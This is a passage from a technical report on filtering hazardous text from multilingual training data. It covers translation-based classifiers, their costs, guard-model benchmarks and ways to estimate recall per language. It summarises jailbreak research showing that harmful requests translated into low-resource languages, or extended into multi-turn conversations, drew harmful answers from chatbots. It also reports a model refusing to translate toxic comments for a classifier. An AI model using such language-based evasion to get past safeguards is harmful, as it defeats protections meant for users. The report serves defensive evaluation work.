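To measure some of the effects in Norwegian, Idahl and colleagues trained four language models with the same design, two on native text and two on translations from English. The models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and at answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. The models trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests, so tests that come from English can hide the weaknesses of translated data.

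A classifier can also learn to detect translationese instead of hazardous content. Suppose a developer uses translated papers as the hazardous Russian examples and ordinary Russian web pages as the harmless ones. The classifier can separate the two groups by recognising translations, and may then miss a hazardous protocol that a Russian scientist wrote in Russian. Translating the harmless examples too removes this shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) did this for its guard model, translating each harmful example together with a closely matched harmless one. It also told the translation program what a native speaker's message should look like in each language.

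Those instructions required Hindi to be written in Devanagari, never in Latin letters, so a classifier trained only on these translations would have no examples of the Latin-letter Hindi that many people type. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* includes Latin-letter versions for the twelve larger languages, and a developer could convert translated seeds in the same way.

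Guard models trained on translations have weaknesses on native text. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that they perform poorly on tests written around Southeast Asian cultures. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Abdullahi and colleagues in which English-centred guard models had sharply lower F1 scores on prompts fully adapted to African languages. Local norms probably explain part of both results.

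A more serious problem is that translated English material can't cover hazards that only local sources describe. The WMDP papers reflect English-language biomedical research. An old report from a Soviet institute or a regional catalogue of pesticides may describe materials and procedures that no English seed mentions. The classifier may still catch such a document if it resembles the seeds, but otherwise the developer needs examples originally written in the target language. Specialists who read the language could label real documents that the classifier scores as borderline, although these will tend to resemble the examples it was trained on.

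### Translating every document into English

A developer who translates the documents into English doesn't have to train a new classifier. The English filter checks each translation, and if it flags a hazard, the program removes the original. This method also avoids translating seeds out of English, which is the weaker direction for many low-resource languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026).

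*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta and two universities, compares this approach with classifying the original text. It covers toxic comments in 17 languages and measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The table shows the best result for each approach. Unlike the "specialised" classifiers, the "general" ones, mostly based on multilingual encoders, had not been trained on the dataset used for the test. The other column shows the best combination of a translation program and a classifier that can process English.

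| Language | General classifier, original text | Translation, then classifier | Specialised classifier, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
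| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |

Translation beat the general classifiers in 13 of the 16 languages where the two could be compared. But in four of the 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so only nine of the wins mean much. Hindi also scored below 0.5, and its test data came from the same source as the data for those four languages. The low scores may therefore reflect a fault in that data or a different idea of what counts as abusive.

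The comparison is also somewhat biased towards translation, because the researchers picked the best result for each approach after seeing the scores, and translation had more combinations to pick from. With one fixed classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

With a trained classifier, translation helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation programs than in small languages. But when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the trained classifier, it judged translated comments better than the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. *No One Fits All* (2026) reports a similar pattern for exam questions, where translation helped most in languages with the worst translations. These results are compatible if the benefit depends on how well the translation program handles a language compared with the model that would otherwise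 read the original. Some language models are so weak in small languages that even a poor translation helps.

Some language models refuse to translate harmful text. In the Meta experiments, Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some of the toxic comments, so the classifier never received them in readable form. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse. Text about nerve agents might well cause more refusals than insults do, but a hazard filter could flag refused documents for inspection.

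Translation can also lose the words that the filter needs. If a program translates "Rotz", the German word for glanders, as "snot", the translation of a German paper on glanders won't contain the English keyword. The recall rates of translation and filtering multiply, as in a two-stage filter. If enough evidence of the hazard survives translation in 90% of hazardous documents, and the English filter catches 95% of those, total recall is 85.5%.

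### The cost of translating a trillion tokens

The translation speeds that Idahl and colleagues report allow a rough estimate for translating a corpus of one trillion tokens into English. The estimate assumes that a token equals four characters or three quarters of a word, that a translation has as many tokens as the original, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, and that translation into English runs as fast as the translation out of English that they measured.

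| Translation program | Reported speed or price | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation models (75–230 million parameters) | 700 million words in 23–30 hours on two chips | 49,000–64,000 | $0.10–0.13 million |
| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens per second per chip | 278,000 | $0.56 million |
| Language model, 72 billion parameters | 400 tokens per second per chip | 694,000 | $1.4 million |
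| Google Cloud Translation | $20 per million characters | – | $80 million |

The real cost could be several times higher. Idahl and colleagues produced 2.2 trillion tokens with the two larger models in about 3.1 million chip-hours, nearly four times as many chip-hours as the reported speeds imply. Some of that time may have gone into tests or translations they did not release. With the same overhead, the 9-billion-parameter model would need about a million chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million. Translating a corpus like Apertus's, with about 6 trillion non-English tokens, would cost six times as much.

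A large developer could have enough compute for this, but classifying the original text might be a better use of it. A model has to generate a translation one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel. At a sustained 125 trillion operations per second, a 9-billion-parameter model could read a trillion tokens in about 40,000 A100 hours, a seventh of the time it needs to translate them. Translation is worth the extra compute only if the English filter is much better than a multilingual model of that size.

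Some of the translations already exist. The AI company Hugging Face used Gemma 3 27B to translate parts of FineWeb-2 from more than 500 languages into English. According to InfoQ, the resulting dataset has more than a trillion tokens of parallel text, and each entry refers to the original web page. A developer could run an English hazard filter over these translations and remove the original pages of any it flags from a corpus. But the dataset includes at most 50 billion tokens per language, so it leaves out much of the text in languages like Russian. It also omits languages whose text comes mainly from Bible and Wikipedia sites.

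### Translating only a selection

A developer could reduce the cost by translating only documents that a faster program has selected. If that program selected 5% of the corpus, the 9-billion-parameter model would need about 14,000 chip-hours at the reported speed, or $28,000. But total recall could then be no higher than the faster program's recall, as with a keyword stage.

Each selection method misses different documents. The English keyword list would miss a forum post written entirely in everyday Russian. Translated keywords would find more such posts, but not ones that use slang or a local brand name instead of the listed terms. A multilingual classifier with a low threshold doesn't need particular words, though it may rank documents poorly in languages its encoder has barely learned.

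If translated keywords and a multilingual classifier each found 70% of the hazardous documents, and their misses were independent, together they would find 91%. The actual gain would be smaller, because both are likely to miss short texts in small languages.

Another possibility is to translate everything with a small translation model, then use a larger one to retranslate whatever the English filter flags at a low threshold. The small models would take 49,000–64,000 chip-hours for a trillion tokens, more than it would take to run a 9-billion-parameter model on the originals. Their translations may be good enough for a first pass. In a study by Idahl and colleagues, native speakers of seven European languages rated them close to those of general-purpose language models, though below those of the specialised 72-billion-parameter one. But the study used only one speaker per language, each rating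 ten documents translated from English, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well a small model would translate a Hausa or Telugu laboratory protocol into English.

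## How refusals and guard models fare outside English

The evidence researchers cite most often for weak AI safety outside English comes from tests that send chatbots the same harmful requests in many languages and count the refusals. In 2023, chatbots failed to refuse far more often in low-resource languages, which suggests that hazard filters built from English might fail there too. Later results are more mixed, and a chatbot can fail to refuse for reasons unrelated to filtering documents. Guard models are a better guide to how hazard filters perform because they also classify text.

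### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear answers, such as nonsense or answers that only identified the language of the instruction. The table shows English and seven of the 12 languages.

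| Language | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong (Southeast Asia) | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani (South America) | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of instructions in at least one of the last four languages in the table, all of them low-resource, compared with less than 1% in English. The average for each of those four languages alone is 35%.

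For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. Joshi and colleagues later used the resulting test, MultiJail, to measure their guard model's recall. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 4.3% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, 11.3% in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and 14.9% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4's rates, in the same order, were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Shen, Tan and colleagues, in *The Language Barrier*, also found more unsafe answers in languages with less text.

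The two 2023 studies report different rates for low-resource languages mainly because they chose different languages for that group. Both tested GPT-4 in Bengali and found nearly equal rates, 13.3% and 12.7%. Yong and colleagues counted Bengali as a medium-resource language, and their low-resource languages have even less text.

Deng and colleagues also report that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.9% of non-English prompts in a separate test, where they added an English text written to defeat refusals. The rate for English prompts in that test was 72.1%, so language accounts for only a small part of the figure.

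Later chatbots do fairly well on plain translated prompts. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried 47 MultiJail prompts on seven chatbots in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They compare this with ChatGPT's 83.5% in Swahili in 2023, but that figure must come from the test with the added text. The averages in the 2023 paper imply a rate of at most 16.5% for plain Swahili prompts, so the improvement is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

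In longer conversations, the same chatbots gave harmful answers much more often, and they did so more in English than in most of the African languages. The average rate was 72.7% in English, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa. The Zulu and Xhosa conversations also produced more nonsense, and Marx and Dunaiski suspect that poor translations lowered the rates of harmful answers in those two languages.

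### Separating the causes of a failure

A high rate of harmful answers in Swahili could mean that the chatbot refuses too little in every language, that it handles Swahili badly, or that a few prompts get harmful answers specifically in Swahili. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, giving 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers as safe or unsafe, and on a sample its verdicts matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97%.

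Zhang and colleagues then used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the chatbots are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as a right one. The formula is

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
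|---|---|
| *θ* | the chatbot's general tendency to answer safely |
| *δ* | how far that tendency changes in the given language |
| *β* | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| *γ* | how much harder the language makes prompts in general |
| *τ* | how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| *α* | how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones |

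The formula subtracts the total difficulty from the chatbot's safety in that language and multiplies the difference by *α*. The logistic function σ then turns the result into a probability. If safety and difficulty are equal, the chance of a safe answer is 50%.

Suppose *α* is 1 and a chatbot's safety exceeds a prompt's English difficulty by 3 points. The chatbot then answers safely 95% of the time in English. In a language that makes every prompt half a point harder, it answers safely 92% of the time. If the prompt also has a *τ* of 2.5 in that language, the rate drops to 50%.

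The terms *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero in English, so they measure differences from English. But the data alone can't show whether Thai is harder in general or whether many Thai prompts each happen to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and kept their *τ* close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a method that kept *τ* small unless there was strong evidence for a larger value. The estimates depend partly on such choices, including the choice of reference language. When another language replaced English as the reference, on average only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps stayed on the list.

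#### When English is the worst language

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The count of 22 makes the pattern look more widespread than it is, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. English was worst for six of the 16 models.

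Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's configurations gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages involve far fewer unsafe answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts. Another model found signs of misunderstanding in 2.2% of Grok's answers in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. Without those answers, English was still 6 to 10 points worse than each of the three. The check counted only obvious failures, such as a reply that Grok couldn't read the language, and would have treated a vague, useless answer to a half-understood prompt as normal. But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed harmful answers in English where the same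 model had briefly refused in a low-resource language.

On XSafety, another multilingual test, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations no longer showed this pattern, while eight GPT configurations now did. The effect appears on both tests, but which models show it seems to depend on the test.

#### What explains the gaps on particular prompts

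Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, the gap for a given prompt in a given language. This may understate the effect of bad translations, because MultiJail contains few of them. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. Prompts with poor translations had an average *τ* of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those with good translations.

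Bad translations also caused some of the most extreme results. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved a severe mistranslation. One translation turned the word for illegal drugs into the word for medicine, so an apparently unsafe answer could be a reasonable reply to the mistranslated question. The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps, and thought cultural differences might explain 12 of them. One of these prompts, for example, referred to American social security numbers.

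Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, which would matter for hazard filters, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average *τ* was 4.02 for theft, 2.78 for fraud, 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination. At least seven of the 18 theft entries come from a single prompt about car theft that was garbled in the Bengali translation. Without those seven, the theft average would be about 2.1, slightly below the one for discrimination. The weapons average doesn't depend on one prompt in this way, but the average for fraud, which isn't a physical harm, is just as high. Across all prompts, language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in *τ*.

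The study covers only closed models, mostly their developers' smaller and cheaper versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest chatbots.

### Guard models in African languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guard models instead of chatbots. They started from a Google project in which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists from six African countries wrote questions likely to draw bad answers from an AI system. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their youth protects them from the harms of smoking.

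For each English question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules that a chatbot should follow in that country. Two other language models then wrote conversations of three to five turns. In one version the chatbot follows the rules, and in the other it breaks at least one. A guard model has to identify the conversations in which the chatbot breaks a rule.

Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into 11 African languages. They had a language model score the translations of the test items and discarded every item whose rules or conversation scored below 70%. They chose this cutoff by comparing the model's scores with the judgements of four native speakers, who each read 20 items in one language. Translations into Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, scored so badly that they dropped the language. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages,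 but it kept only 98 of the 388 Igbo items and 39 of the 144 Nyanja items. Because only the items that translated well remain, the results probably overstate how well the models do in these languages.

The table gives F1 scores for seven of the eight guard models and for two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek 3.1.

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Everything in the African language |
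|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The middle column comes closest to a hazard filter that prompts a large model, since a developer can leave the definition of hazardous text in English. The strongest models lose 11 to 15 points in that column. All models with 20 billion parameters or more score even lower when the rules are also in the African language.

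Some of the middling F1 scores are little or no better than a guard model would get by flagging every conversation. The models wrote the conversations in pairs, one meant to break a rule and one not, so about half should be violations. Flagging them all would give 100% recall, about 50% precision and an F1 of about 66.7. CultureGuard, which Joshi and colleagues trained, scores almost exactly that when everything is in the African language, and PolyGuard scores lower.

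Both of these models missed a smaller share of the violations in the African languages than in English. CultureGuard's F1 still fell by 20 points, so it must have raised many more false alarms in the African languages. A hazard filter with this fault would delete a lot of harmless Hausa or Zulu text. Most of the other models missed more violations in the African languages than in English, and a filter that did the same would let hazardous text into the training data.

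Performance also varies among the African languages. With English rules, some of the models misjudged an average of 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Random guessing would misjudge about 50%. Translation errors don't seem to explain the higher error rate in Ewe, because the Ewe translations had some of the highest quality scores. However, no native speaker checked those scores.

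### What carries over to data filters

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others as well, which suggests that refusals depend more on a general tendency to refuse than on a separate judgement about each subject. Differences in this tendency seem to explain the cases where English is worst, since the same Grok models refused requests in low-resource languages that they answered in English. A hazard filter is a separate classifier that scores documents and has no such tendency, so the Grok results give no reason to expect a filter built from English to work better in Bengali than in English.

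A large chatbot's reliable refusals in Swahili don't show that a filter built on a small English encoder will work in Swahili, because the chatbot has learned a lot of the language and the encoder may have learned almost none.

Poor language skills also affect chatbots and filters in opposite ways. To give a harmful answer, a chatbot has to understand the request, fail to refuse it and write something useful. If it barely knows the language, its answer may be worthless and therefore harmless, which Deng and colleagues suspect sometimes happened in their tests. But a filter that barely knows the language can't recognise a hazardous document, and the model being trained may still learn from it.

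In the 2023 results, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 29% of harmful instructions in Hmong and 43% in Scots Gaelic, so by that measure it was safer in Hmong. But it refused only 5% of the instructions in Hmong, compared with 45% in Scots Gaelic. A filter that detected only what GPT-4 refused would have missed far more in Hmong. Refusals are a rough substitute for detections, because GPT-4 may have recognised some instructions as harmful without refusing them. Even so, a low rate of harmful answers in a language isn't evidence that a filter would work in that language.

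A guard model, like a filter, lets through harmful text that it fails to recognise. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how training data can cause this error or the opposite one, flagging harmless text. In early tests, harmful prompts translated from English got past the guard far more often than the English originals. When the developers added translations of harmful examples only, the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

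The project also had trouble using a large language model to check translations. In a trial with 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts, the model rejected 29 that a manual review found accurate. Developers who want a large model to label hazardous text in small languages may see similar errors.

Training examples in the target languages can nearly close the gap, at least for languages with a fair amount of text. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.9% on user prompts in ten Indian languages and 89.1% in English, after training on data in all of them. This agrees with the results of Bansal and Mishra, and of Joshi and colleagues, who used translated examples.

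Guard models and hazard filters are designed to detect different things. HaloGuard is trained on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ mainly in purpose, so it learns to judge the user's intent. A scientific paper contains no request and usually has a legitimate purpose, but it may include a procedure that a hazard filter is meant to remove.

Text length matters less, because HaloGuard can check texts longer than its 1,200-token limit in overlapping windows, much as the *Deep Ignorance* filter does with its chunks. But most of its training examples are short. The translated prompts had a median length of 51 tokens, so few of them can resemble a page of laboratory methods.

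The style of the text may matter more. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write test items directly in 13 language settings, including English, based on AI rules from each region. Some requests break a rule openly, while others have the same purpose but read like professional or official enquiries. The test also includes chatbot responses that break a rule without sounding malicious. The table shows the recall of three guard models, averaged over the languages.

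| Guard model | Open requests | Professional-sounding requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| CultureGuard's guard model | 59% | 14% | 9% |

Part of the low recall may come from disagreement about what counts as unsafe, because the labels follow regional rules. Gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each item, while the other two models used their own fixed categories. But such disagreement can't easily explain why recall is so much lower for professional-sounding requests than for open requests that break the same rules. Scientific papers in every language are normally written in formal, technical prose, so a developer who reused a guard model as a hazard filter might miss more hazardous documents because of their style than because of their language.

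## Measuring how much a filter catches in each language

A single recall figure for a multilingual corpus mostly reflects recall in English. For example, a hypothetical corpus might contain 10,000 hazardous documents, most of them in English, so the English documents would largely determine the overall figure.

| Language group | Hazardous documents | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
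| English | 9,000 | 95% | 8,550 | 450 |
| Other large languages | 900 | 70% | 630 | 270 |
| Low-resource languages | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 91.9% | 9,190 | 810 |

The filter misses nine out of ten hazardous documents in low-resource languages, but this barely affects its pooled recall of 91.9%, which would fall only to 91.8% if it missed all of them. A developer who wanted to raise pooled recall would do best to work on English, because going from 95% to 96% there catches 90 more documents, while going from 10% to 95% in the low-resource languages catches 85.

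The group with the worst recall also has the fewest misses, and more than half of the missed documents are in English. A developer therefore needs both columns, recall to see where the filter misses the largest share and the number of misses to see how much hazardous text reaches the model.

Averages across languages hide failures in real tests too. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on English prompts and on translations into seven languages used in Southeast Asia. It measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0 in English and averaged 78.3 in the other seven. In Burmese it scored 58.3, which is no better than random scoring, since 58% of the prompts were harmful. It flagged none of the 349 harmful Burmese prompts.

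Google's ShieldGemma 2B also did badly in Burmese, with an F1 of 8.2, but its AUPRC was 74.0. It ranked the prompts better than chance, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the OpenAI service. Recall at the threshold in use shows how much a filter misses, and a ranking measure like AUPRC helps show whether a different threshold would improve it.

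Accuracy, the share of all documents that a filter sorts correctly, is even less informative than pooled recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested a filter built from ten keywords on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate, because 94% of the comments were harmless.

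An EU law requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall. The law also requires the largest platforms to break their figures down by official EU language, but it doesn't cover the filtering of training data.

### How many documents someone would have to read

Suppose a developer has a random sample of *n* hazardous documents in one language, and the filter caught all of them. If the filter's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately

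*m* = 3/*n*

If a filter misses none of 60 hazardous documents, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%.

Finding those 60 documents is the hard part. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a random sample would need about six million documents to contain 60 hazardous ones. At a minute per document, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, for a single language.

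Reading only the documents that the filter kept doesn't make this easier. At a miss rate of 5%, one in two million of those documents would be a miss, and by the same formula, ruling out a rate that high would require reading six million of them.

Smaller samples can be badly misleading. If a sample of kept documents contains no hazardous ones, the usual estimate of recall is 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, describes a scenario in which this estimate is strongly biased upward. Suppose a filter catches only 10% of the hazardous documents in a language where one document in 100,000 is hazardous. A developer who reads 100,000 kept documents has a 41% chance of finding no hazardous ones, and might then report 100% recall.

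Showing that a filter fails takes far fewer documents than showing that it works. If a filter caught one of ten randomly sampled hazardous Hausa documents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 0.3% to 45%. That would be enough to conclude that the filter misses more than half of the hazardous text in Hausa.

### Reading more of the likely documents

A developer can save labour by reading more of the documents that a classifier scores as likely hazards, then correcting for the uneven sampling. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on rare categories, gives a formula for F-scores that includes recall as a special case:

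estimated recall = (total weight of the hazardous documents that the filter caught) / (total weight of all hazardous documents in the sample)

Each document's weight is *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection in a plain random sample and *q* is the chance the developer gave it. A document with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. Every document, including those with the lowest scores, needs a nonzero chance of selection.

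People judge whether each document is hazardous, and the classifier only affects which documents they read. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it. In their simulation on the news comments, dividing the unfiltered comments into bands by score cut the labelling by up to half.

Other tests also found savings. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 items from each of ten bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates to 0.014, from 0.034 with random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined bands with extra sampling of likely errors. For a program that misread 1% of handwritten digits, random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels to be equally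 precise. On breast cancer data, sampling likely errors without the bands was slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

Even a ninefold reduction would leave about 670,000 of the six million documents to read. The reduction is also likely to be smallest in the languages where the classifier is weakest.

Suppose a filter has kept one million documents in some language. The developer reads 2,000 of the 10,000 that the classifier scored highest and finds ten hazardous ones, which suggests about 50 misses among those 10,000. They also read 2,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the 3/*n* formula, those 990,000 documents could still include up to 1,485 misses. The real number is probably far lower if the classifier works well in this language, but the developer can't assume that it does, because the samples are meant to test it.

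### Checking a filter against a second method

Researchers can also estimate a filter's recall without reading a random sample of millions of documents. They search the same corpus with a second method and have people confirm which of its finds are hazardous. The share of confirmed finds that the filter also caught is an estimate of its recall. If the second method finds 50 hazardous documents and the filter caught 40 of them, the estimate is 80%.

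The estimate is only right if the second method is as likely to find a document the filter missed as one it caught. Usually both methods do better on the same easy documents. Suppose a corpus has 500 easy hazardous documents, of which each method finds 90%, and 500 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. The filter's true recall is 50%. The second method finds 450 easy documents and 50 hard ones. The filter caught 405 of those easy documents and 5 of the hard ones, so the estimated recall is 410 out of 500, or 82%.

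The best second method for checking a filter is one that misses documents for different reasons than the filter does. For a filter built on a multilingual encoder, that could be a search for translated keywords. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built and searched their index of the Apertus data with less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the Apertus models, so computing requirements needn't rule out such a check. But a keyword search would be a poor check on a filter that starts with keywords, because both would miss many of the same documents.

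Every confirmed hazard that a search finds in the filtered corpus is one the filter missed, so this approach gives a minimum number of misses even when the recall estimate is unreliable. It can't give a maximum, because the calculation leaves out hazardous documents that no method finds. Adding a third method helps only if it can find documents that the first two cannot.

### Planting test documents

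Instead of searching a corpus for rare hazards, a developer can add known ones. They translate a set of hazardous English documents into each language, mix them into the crawl before the language labeller runs, and count how many the filter removes. They then delete any of the added documents that remain before training. This tests the whole process, including errors in language labelling, whereas Anthropic's synthetic documents tested classifiers on their own.

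Sixty planted documents per language would be enough for the 3/*n* calculation. Using the same 60 in every language also makes comparisons easier. If the filter removes the English version of a document and keeps the Hausa one, the difference can't be due to the subject, although it could be due to a bad translation.

The result applies only to the planted documents, and the hazardous documents already in the corpus may be quite different. Like translated seeds, translated test documents lack the regional names and typing habits of native authors. The test is especially easy if the same translation program produced the classifier's training examples, because the classifier may have learned to detect translationese. The developer also must not have used the planted documents to build the filter.

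### Translated and natively written tests

*SEA-SafeguardBench* can be used to compare translated tests with native ones, though only for guard models and short prompts. For the translated set, Tasawong and colleagues took examples from three English safety tests, ran them through Google's translation program and had native speakers edit every translation. For the native set, speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts about local subjects such as festivals and landmarks, both in their own language and in English.

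On average, AUPRC was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on the translated prompts, and 6.1 points lower on the native ones. The two averages are close, but the results for individual models vary more.

| Model | Drop from English, translated prompts | Drop from English, native prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.7 | 8.9 |
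| Google Model Armor | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| X-Guard | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3 | 16.1 |

X-Guard loses about three points outside English on translated prompts, but 11 on prompts that native speakers wrote. Llama Guard 3 loses more on the translated prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that a translated test is a good substitute for a native one, or predict whether it will overstate or understate the loss.

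The comparison also favors translation, because native speakers had corrected every sentence. Most developers would use raw machine translations, as Bansal and Mishra did for CREST. CREST then did much worse on one of its two naturally collected test sets. In both cases, the subject matter changed along with the origin of the text, so translation doesn't explain all of the difference.

A reasonable compromise would be to test a hazard filter in each language on a large set of translated documents and a small set originally written in that language. Even a few dozen native documents would be enough to reveal a much lower recall than on the translated ones. If recall is similar on both sets, the translated set is probably good enough to track changes in the filter.

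### Who can label the documents

All of these methods except planting require someone who can judge whether a document is hazardous. For a Khmer document, that person has to read Khmer and know enough biology or chemistry to tell a dangerous protocol from a routine one. Few people can do both, and some of those who can may work in sensitive jobs.

Finding people who know the language can be difficult even when the task needs no scientific training. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 students at leading universities in Southeast Asia to judge everyday prompts, including 15 for Thai but only three for Filipino. They found nobody for Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor or Laos who met their requirements.

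Language models are the obvious alternative, but researchers often use them in languages where they haven't checked the models' judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers in which a language model judged text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight never checked the judge against human or reference labels, and three of those covered low-resource languages. Others checked it in only some of their languages. One paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such a check is least needed.

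When researchers have measured agreement, they usually report kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Simple percentages would be misleading for rare hazards. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a judge that labelled every document harmless would agree with a perfect human labeller 99.999% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

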